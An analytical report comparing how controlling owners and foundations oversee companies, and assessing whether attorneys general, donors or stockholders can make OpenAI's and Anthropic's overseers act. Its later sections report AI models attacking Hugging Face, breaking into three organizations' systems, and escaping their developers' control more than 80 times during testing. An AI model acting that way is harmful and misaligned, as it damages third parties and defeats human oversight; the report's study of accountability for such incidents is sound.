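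The voting figures for the first two companies come from Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), both from April. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's expected share of the votes after SpaceX's June offering, and The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported his equity stake.

Alphabet is the only one of the three companies whose chief executive doesn't control the votes. Sundar Pichai has less than 1% of them, while the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have 27.4% and 25.3%. Neither founder has a majority alone, but together they can replace the board, which can replace Pichai. Both gave up their executive posts in 2019. Since then, they aren't publicly known to have used their votes to remove a director or reverse one of Pichai's decisions.

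Dominant shareholders use their votes to keep control. At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, every management proposal passed and all ten shareholder proposals failed. One of the ten, which would have given each share one vote, received about 31% of the votes. If the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voted against it, close to three quarters of the other votes must have supported it.

Alphabet therefore supports the quiet-owner view, at least on how often owners openly challenge management. Two people with undisputed control have gone almost seven years without a public fight with management. However, the voting record understates their influence. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Brin came out of retirement to help with Google's AI work, and quotes an engineer who calls him "incredibly hands-on". Managers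 have good reason to listen when someone with a quarter of the votes suggests a change of direction in the office, and no vote takes place. Anthropic's trustees have no such everyday presence at the company.

The controlling owners of Meta and SpaceX run the companies themselves, so they have no separate management to overrule. Meta's shareholders put forward ten proposals in 2026, and the board recommended voting against all of them. The proposals included requests for a report on tying executives' pay to improvements in child safety and for an assessment of how Meta's AI chatbots affect data protection. Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat any of them alone. An earlier proposal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, was a request that the company publish separate results for each class of stock, because the combined totals don't show how the other shareholders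 voted.

The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder proposals on the issue. The proposals might not have prevented any harm, but the shareholders had identified an expensive problem and could not make Zuckerberg address it.

Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk would therefore keep the power to elect that majority even if his share of the total vote fell below half, as long as he held most of the ten-vote shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company's warning that he can "control our business and affairs". Anthropic's Founder LLC also gives founders a majority of the general vote, but seven people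 share that majority and the Trust fills four board seats.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. The Decoder explained at the time that state law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. In May 2024 the company gave up that status. CNBC found the change in state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

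Few people seem to have noticed this for more than a year. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies that had incorporated as public benefit corporations. During much of this time, Musk was fighting OpenAI in court over its own change of structure.

OpenAI's restructuring took ten months after its board published the first plan, and two attorneys general obtained major changes. xAI needed no nonprofit's or trust's consent, and it had no charity for a state official to protect. Only its controlling shareholder could enforce its public benefit promise, so he could drop it whenever he wanted.

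In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, which had taken over the social network X a year earlier. Musk controlled all three. SpaceX went public on 12 June, and four days later an investor group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Nobody can outvote Musk at SpaceX, but talented people can still leave, and this may be the main check on him apart from the law.

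### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, the London laboratory that became the centre of Google's AI research, tried for years to get an outside overseer. Its founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. They began negotiating for more independence in late 2015.

DeepMind's founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, who would have settled disagreements between the two companies. The founders also prepared to leave if Google refused, under a plan that called for $5 billion of outside money, including $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman. In mid-2017 Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, told the whole staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would become a separate organization. Google sent the proposal back a few weeks later, covered in corrections.

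DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more autonomy ended in April 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's founders had wanted a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board would review the laboratory's work. Most of the board's members would be senior Google executives.

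The founders had little bargaining power because Google already owned DeepMind. They could threaten to leave, but leaving meant giving up what Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls "a parent company that prints cash". They would have had to raise money constantly, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Google would presumably have kept the technology. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave much more convincingly in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

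DeepMind has since become steadily less separate from Google. In 2023, Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In February 2025, as Nolan recounts, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its published principles. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned after months of trying to change the decision from within.

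Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. The new head of operations reports directly to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, but Google said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

An independent board might have approved of the Pentagon contract, as many people in the industry did. But DeepMind's founders had sold the company on a condition about military use, and twelve years later no separate body could decide whether the condition still applied. This is good evidence that the designers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures were right to put their overseers' powers into charters and contracts. Much also depends on when founders seek such oversight. Anthropic began planning its trust at its first funding round, whereas DeepMind's founders asked for theirs after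 they had sold the company.

### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling interest in an ordinary business. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* gives Hershey, the Indian group Tata and the watchmaker Rolex as examples, but the form is most common in Denmark, where such foundations control about a quarter of the 100 largest companies. The foundation's board members appoint their own successors and can't be replaced by anyone outside the board. Their pay doesn't depend on the company's profits.

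This is much like the OpenAI Foundation and the Trust, and economists have good reasons to expect it to work badly. Slides by the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School list several: the people in charge don't gain personally from higher profits, the foundation has most of its wealth in one company, no bidder can take the company over, and managers may come to dominate the foundation that is supposed to oversee them.

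Foundation-owned companies seem to do about as well as others. The slides summarize studies from Denmark and Germany in which these companies were roughly as profitable as companies with private owners, and the Danish results didn't depend on tax advantages or monopoly. Foundation-owned companies also tend to take less risk and grow more slowly. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews evidence from five countries or regions and concludes that the model is financially sustainable but requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

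In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), Hansmann and Thomsen investigated what good governance might consist of. They studied 110 Danish companies and compared foundations with one another instead of with ordinary investors. An earlier version, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, used data on 113 companies from 2003 to 2008.

Their main measure, "managerial distance", combines several features of a foundation's structure into one score. The score is higher when the foundation's board is more separate from the people who run the company, for example because different people sit on the two boards. They found that companies with more distant foundations performed better. Their explanation is that a foundation board with some distance behaves like an owner and judges the company by its results, whereas a board that helps to run the company ends up judging its own work.

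The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that distance improves performance. A foundation may keep its distance because the company is doing well and move closer when the company gets into trouble. Larger or older companies might also be both more profitable and more likely to have a separate foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen couldn't assign foundations to companies at random. Danish foundations may also differ from those elsewhere.

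If the result does hold at AI companies, it is unfavorable for OpenAI, whose two boards have nearly the same members. Anthropic's trustees would score as much more distant.

But the Danish studies measure financial performance, which a distant board can follow by reading the accounts. Auditors check the figures, competitors publish similar ones, and a bad year shows up within months. No comparable figure shows whether an AI company is being careful enough. A trustee who keeps their distance from Anthropic can follow its revenue but not how close an experiment came to going wrong. The Danish studies therefore don't show whether distance helps or hinders someone overseeing safety.

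### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation had about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It holds both through an investment company, Novo Holdings. The Foundation funds research and humanitarian work, but its purposes also include providing a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business.

For years there was little sign of conflict. Then Novo Nordisk lost its lead in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and by May 2025 its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak the previous summer. That month the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. At the Foundation's request, its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016.

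A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced 9,000 job cuts in September. The Foundation still wasn't satisfied with the board. The board's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add some new expertise while keeping most of the existing directors, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the company announced that the board and the Foundation had failed to agree and that Lund and the six other independent directors would step down. Shareholders met on 14 November to elect their replacements, including Sørensen as chair.

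The Foundation didn't have to vote any directors out, because they knew it had enough votes to do so and left before the meeting. A list of formal removals would therefore miss one of the most forceful uses of control by any foundation in recent years. This fits the quiet-owner view of how power should work, except that the Foundation's use of power was publicly visible.

The change also lasted, although it removed more directors than OpenAI removed executives when it dismissed Altman. The Foundation had prepared by watching the board from the inside for five months, and it had a successor who knew the business better than almost anyone. More importantly, Novo Nordisk's value lies largely in patents, factories and approved drugs, which the company would have kept if angry managers had resigned. Eli Lilly couldn't have hired Novo Nordisk's staff to continue the same work, as Microsoft offered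 to do with OpenAI's.

The Foundation moved closer to the company because the company was doing badly, and this kind of response to poor performance is one alternative explanation for Hansmann and Thomsen's result. Sørensen now chairs both organizations, as Taylor does at OpenAI. If distance does improve performance, the arrangement that solved the 2025 crisis could cause trouble later.

The Foundation was angry because it thought the board had responded too slowly to a competitor, and most investors were unhappy about the same thing. The case shows that a nonprofit owner can replace a board quickly and make the change last when its aims match those of investors. It doesn't show what would have happened if the Foundation had wanted Novo Nordisk to sell fewer drugs.

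### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

Milton Hershey gave control of his chocolate company to a trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans. By 2002 the Hershey Trust had about 77% of the votes and 31% of the shares. Those shares made up more than half of its wealth, and the trustees decided to sell because they thought it unwise to have so much of the school's money in one company.

The company's chief executive, Richard Lenny, preferred to buy back some of the trust's shares. The trustees overruled him and told the company to look for a buyer. Their plan became public on 25 July.

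Workers, former pupils and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested because a buyer might close factories in a town that had grown up around the company. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, went to court in August to stop the trust from selling without a judge's approval. The trustees pointed out that his office had earlier encouraged them to diversify. On 4 September the judge issued a temporary order blocking any sale.

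Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered $12.5 billion for the company, and Nestlé and Cadbury made a lower joint offer. On 17 September the trustees voted 10–7 to reject Wrigley's offer and end the sale. An appeals court upheld the judge's order the next day. Most of the trustees soon left, and Pennsylvania's legislature made any future sale harder.

Before the plan became public, the stock market valued Hershey at roughly $8.5 billion. The trust held 31% of the shares, so it gave up about $1.2 billion that Wrigley would have paid it above that value. It is doubtful that this was good for the school. It may well have been good for the town, which wasn't the trust's main beneficiary.

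As at OpenAI in 2023, the overseer had the votes and the company's management complied, but the decision didn't last. The opposition came from different groups than at OpenAI. Investors would have gained from the sale and mostly wanted it, but an elected official, a judge and the trust's neighbours stopped it.

Like the two attorneys general in OpenAI's restructuring, Fisher pressed a charity to keep control of a company. But the trustees in Fisher's case had a reasonable argument that selling would serve their mission better. An attorney general who stops a large change may be protecting the charity, but may instead be protecting voters who prefer things as they are.

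The Hershey Trust used its power again in 2007, replacing most of the company's directors after results had worsened. Nobody reversed that decision. The trust had the votes either to replace the board or to sell the company, but replacing the board over poor results was easier to carry through.

### Motive, stake and the need for money

| Overseer | Main aim | Share of the company's value | Company's need for new investors |
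| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page and Brin at Alphabet | Their own | About 6% | Small |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | A strong business, research and humanitarian work | About 28% | Small |
| Hershey Trust in 2002 | Income for a school | 31% | Small |
| OpenAI Foundation | AGI that benefits humanity | 26% in October 2025, probably less since | Very large |
| Anthropic's Trust | The long-term benefit of humanity | None | Very large |

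The controlling shareholders of Novo Nordisk and Hershey took decisive action to improve a company's performance or protect an endowment. Neither turned down money because taking it would be dangerous, so these cases are not evidence of whether such a decision would hold at OpenAI or Anthropic. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a motive closer to this one, but they lost their dispute.

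An owner with billions of dollars in one company has a strong financial reason to watch it. When Novo Nordisk's shares fell, the Novo Nordisk Foundation lost money it could have given away, and it acted within months. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar reason to watch for commercial failure but a weaker reason to watch for safety problems, which may not affect the share price until something goes badly wrong. Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to watch for either.

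Sørensen knew enough to judge Novo Nordisk's board because he had been the company's chief executive for 16 years and attended the board's meetings for months before he acted. Brin works alongside Google's engineers. Paul Christiano is the nearest equivalent at OpenAI, but he has only one vote on the Foundation's board. None of Anthropic's current trustees has comparable experience.

Novo Nordisk and Hershey have funded themselves mainly from sales, so their foundations don't have to persuade new investors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic need far more outside capital relative to what they earn. Alphabet is in between. Axios reports that it was funding a smaller share of its AI expansion with debt than any other large cloud company. Even so, it prepared a share offering in 2026 that would have left the ten-vote shares with about 58.8% of the votes.

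Raising money doesn't necessarily weaken the person in control. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1% before the offering. SpaceX had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and had already committed much of the money from the offering to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum. It still raised $75 billion, and Musk's expected share of the votes fell by less than three percentage points. Investors will accept almost no say as long as they trust the person in control to want a higher share price.

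That is harder to promise on behalf of a body whose purpose is to put something else first. Anthropic's successful listing in November 2026 suggests that investors will accept even a body of this kind, which counts against the simplest version of the drift view. But they bought shares in a company whose overseers had never publicly cost them anything. A much better test would be the first funding round after an overseer had blocked a profitable model, but there hasn't been one.

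Staff are also more mobile in AI than in an industry like chocolate making, where a foundation that owns a factory has little reason to worry that its employees will leave and start an identical one. Nolan reports that in a single week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google's controlling shareholders could do nothing to prevent this except offer more money.

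### How much quiet is normal

The foundations' records suggest that it is normal for them to go years without intervening publicly. The Hershey Trust had controlled its company for 84 years before it tried to sell, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2025 change was its most drastic in decades. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* also found that foundation-owned Danish companies replace their managers less often than other companies do. Novo Nordisk and Hershey are well known partly because their foundations acted, so the typical foundation probably intervenes even less.

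Suppose a conscientious owner takes drastic action about once every 20 years, with the same chance each year. The probability that it takes none in T years is e^(−T/20). Anthropic's Trust has been entitled to choose a majority of the board for two years, and an owner of this kind would take no drastic action in about 90% of two-year periods. For an owner who acted about once every five years, the figure would be 67%. Two years without drastic action are therefore very weak evidence of which kind of owner the Trust is, and the OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers for only one year.

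This calculation is weak because it assumes that every year is alike, whereas owners act when something goes wrong. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was quiet while the company prospered, but it replaced most of the board within six months of the announcement that Jørgensen would leave. In 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company, Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems, and both companies changed or outgrew important safety policies. If a foundation stayed quiet through a comparable year at a drug company, owners' usual inactivity would not be enough to explain it.

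A milder response would also have been reasonable. Sørensen began by sitting in on board meetings, months before anyone had to leave. Christiano's appointment in September could be a similar first step at OpenAI, although the restructuring agreements required such an appointment anyway. Anthropic's Trust could have filled Jay Kreps's empty seat during the company's worst summer. Unlike removing a chief executive, filling a board seat rarely makes staff resign or investors leave, so other owners' experience is a weaker excuse for the delay.

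## Who can make an inactive overseer act

Anthropic's trustees left Jay Kreps's board seat empty for more than four months in 2026, and no member of the public could make them fill it. Challenging such inaction requires a legal right to do so and enough information to tell whether the overseers are neglecting their duties or deliberately waiting. Two state attorneys general come closest to having both at OpenAI, but no public official is in that position with Anthropic's Trust.

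### Why the public usually can't sue

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, but few people can sue it for failing to do so. American courts generally allow only the attorney general and a few people with a specific role, such as the charity's own directors, to enforce a charity's purpose. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous for any one of them to speak for the rest, and a charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations on lawyers. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small, identifiable group of beneficiaries, such as the residents of a charitable home, but humanity as a whole is not such a group.

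The public can't enforce a PBC's purpose either. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

People and companies can still sue over harm they have suffered. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, and Hugging Face could seek damages for the attack on its systems. But a court can decide such a case without asking whether an overseer should have stepped in.

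Otherwise, the public can only petition an official. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter sent during the *Musk v. Altman* trial, in which more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence. He had no obligation to do so. The attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name, but doesn't have to.

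### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can act without owning shares in OpenAI or waiting for a complaint, because state law makes him the main supervisor of charitable assets in California, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also claim that this authority covers OpenAI's products as well as its structure. In September 2025, after deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT, they told OpenAI that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

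The agreement that the California Attorney General signed a month later added several continuing rights. Delaware has most of the same ones.

| California's right | When it applies | Use against an inactive safety committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings with the company's senior managers every quarter, and with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year | Regularly | Officials can ask what the SSC has been doing |
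| 21 days' notice | Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California | None |
| Experts at the Foundation's expense | When a transaction requires that notice | None |
| Advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | Before a formal change | None, if the committee keeps its authority but doesn't use it |
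| A lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court | When a dispute arises under the agreement | Possible, if inaction breaches the agreement |

Most of these rights protect against the Foundation giving its powers away. The 21 days don't begin until the notice includes all material facts, which stops OpenAI from using up that time with a vague letter. Bonta has no veto, so if he objects, he has those 21 days to negotiate or go to court.

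The agreement is much weaker against a Foundation that keeps its powers but never uses them, because it lets the SSC halt a release but doesn't say when it must. Bonta would have to rely on general clauses that require the nonprofit's directors to further the mission with loyalty and care. A judge would probably defer to a committee that had studied a risk and accepted it, but a committee that never asked for the test results would be much easier to sue.

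That makes the regular meetings important, because officials could use them to find out which kind of committee OpenAI has. However, the agreement promises meetings with a different committee of the Foundation's board and doesn't mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain presumes that the meetings take place but found nothing public about how often they happen or what the participants discuss.

Jennings said after the restructuring that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to," she told Delaware Public Media (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025). She also expected the safety expert on the SSC to report any problems immediately. Those reports could matter more than the quarterly monitoring, since a committee member would know what to report. But her office has little experience with such work. Her spokesperson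 told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025) that the state rarely intervenes at the level of a corporate charter, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

### What the states did after the attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026, before California sued, fifteen attorneys general from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. They cited consumer protection and privacy laws, which apply to any company. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories, who did not include Bonta or Jennings.

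Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

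The state brought two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. It asks the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled users the same way, the maximum would be $5 billion.

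OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. "We take misalignment seriously," its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

This is the strongest step any official has publicly taken since the restructuring, and the Foundation is a defendant. But neither claim is for breach of charitable duty, so the state could win without proving that the SSC should have done anything differently. Bonta may have chosen these laws because it's easier to prove that a company misled people than that part-time directors neglected a discretionary power. He also negotiated the agreement with OpenAI, which gives him some reason not to argue that it has failed.

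Jennings isn't publicly known to have taken any formal action over the 2026 incidents.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

A donor can sometimes sue a charity, claiming that he gave money for a particular purpose and the charity used it for another. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, made such a claim. Three claims reached trial: that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

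The trial ended on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict didn't bind her, but she said substantial evidence supported it.

Musk filed the suit in August 2024. OpenAI's defence was that the harm he complained of occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims. According to The American Bazaar, those dates were 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third.

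Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but his chances look poor. The judge pointed out that the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thinks such appeals rarely succeed.

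The judgment therefore did not decide whether the nonprofit must use its control over the company. The court never ruled on the main accusations, as the Bloomberg Law headline *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* indicates. Even a win for Musk might not have settled much about oversight, because he was complaining about OpenAI's turn towards profit, most of which happened before the SSC had its present powers.

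The ruling does show how poorly time limits on lawsuits suit cases of gradual neglect. A donor who sues after the first small concession has a weak case, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a pattern to emerge. A donor could try to sue over something new, such as a failure to act in 2026, but would still have to show that the failure broke the terms of the gift.

Musk couldn't make the state take his side either. He included Bonta in the lawsuit, but in early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta based his request partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most private lawsuits in federal court.

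Musk also owns a competitor, so he had a motive to hurt OpenAI whether or not the nonprofit was doing its job. A rival can still be useful, because it has the money for a long case and little reason to settle quietly. Kolter's testimony about the two delays and much of what outsiders know about Altman's dismissal became public because Musk sued.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Delaware lets stockholders sue to enforce a PBC's duty to balance profit against its other interests if they together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, stockholders with less than 2% can also sue if their shares are together worth at least $2 million.

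The listing rule greatly lowers the threshold at a company of Anthropic's size. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% of its stock would be worth $22 billion. Because Anthropic is listed, stockholders need only $2 million of stock, which at that price is 24,097 shares, or about one in every 550,000. A hundred people with $20,000 each could qualify together. OpenAI isn't listed, so its stockholders would need about $17 billion of stock at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A share offering would reduce that to $2 million.

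Anthropic's Trust probably can't bring such a suit itself, because its single share has no economic value. It would have to replace directors instead.

Winning a suit is harder than meeting the threshold to bring one. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out that the board itself decides how to weigh the interests. If Anthropic's directors read a worrying test report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway, a stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose. If they released it without asking for the report, the stockholder might win, because the decision wasn't informed. No well-known Delaware judgment has forced a PBC's board to give the public more weight.

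Stockholders also have little reason to try. Someone with $2 million in Anthropic usually wants the share price to rise, and is at least as likely to complain that directors cared too much about the mission as too little. Activists could afford enough shares in a listed company to sue over too little concern for the mission, but they would be suing the company's directors. The balancing duty doesn't apply to the Trust, so the Trust wouldn't breach it by choosing those directors badly or leaving a seat empty.

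A cheaper option is to ask for documents. Stockholders of a Delaware company can inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, however few shares they own. The minutes could show whether Anthropic's directors discussed the break-ins the company disclosed in July 2026. Stockholders wouldn't get the trustees' own minutes this way.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

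Only the company and certain long-standing stockholders are known to have the right to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Morley and colleagues don't say how much stock those stockholders must have held, or for how long. There is no public record of anyone using the right.

If the trustees became passive, Anthropic's board would have to sue them for not watching the board closely enough. The board would have a much stronger motive to sue trustees who interfered too much.

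Amazon and Google probably meet any plausible ownership test, because both have very large stakes and have held stock for years. But they would lose money if more active trustees delayed a profitable model. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading would presumably have to wait to qualify, even if they cared deeply about the mission.

Until Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1, outsiders couldn't tell whether any stockholders except the very largest could enforce it. They also couldn't tell whether enforcement could make the trustees use a power or only stop them from misusing one, the question that matters most if the trustees are passive. In the three years before the filing, a small investor who suspected neglect would have had to ask Anthropic whether he could sue. Lawyers can now check the terms, but publication doesn't give the public a right to enforce them.

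An attorney general probably can't make the trustees act. Delaware's purpose trust statute covers noncharitable purposes, so the Trust isn't clearly subject to an attorney general's supervision of charities. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He could sue Anthropic under the same consumer and nuisance laws, which might make its testing safer but wouldn't make the trustees act.

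### Whether outside enforcement comes in time

The case for relying on attorneys general is strongest when a company wants to change its structure. The 2025 negotiations took months, and OpenAI couldn't easily complete its restructuring while the states objected. The 21-day notice preserves some of that leverage, because a director who is asked to give up the Class N rights knows that a state official will hear about it beforehand.

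Model releases move much faster than lawsuits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after designating it as Critical. California sued 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and in that time OpenAI had released Astra and paused training twice. An SSC that failed to stop a dangerous release might have to explain itself in court later, but the model would already be in use. The prospect of having to testify may still make committee members read the test results more carefully, but it could also lead them to keep good records while approving everything.

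Officials also need to know what is happening. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. But if the state found out about more than 80 losses of control only "recently", as the complaint says, it doesn't seem to have learned much from the regular meetings. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta is building up his office's AI expertise. That should help officials ask better questions.

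Enforcement also depends on what an official chooses to work on. Both offices handle everything from consumer fraud to crime, and a new attorney general might have no interest in OpenAI. An upcoming election may also influence an official, as it may have influenced Pennsylvania's attorney general in the Hershey case. The federal government could limit the states too. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. A federal ban on state AI regulation would probably threaten rules written for AI more than ordinary charity law, which gives attorneys general a reason not to neglect their charity powers.

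On balance, the attorneys general make it much harder for OpenAI's Foundation to give up its powers, but only slightly harder for it to leave those powers unused. The lawsuit could change this because the Foundation is a defendant, so the state can now seek documents from it. If a judge orders the Foundation to produce the SSC's minutes from May to July 2026, they should show what the committee knew before the attack.
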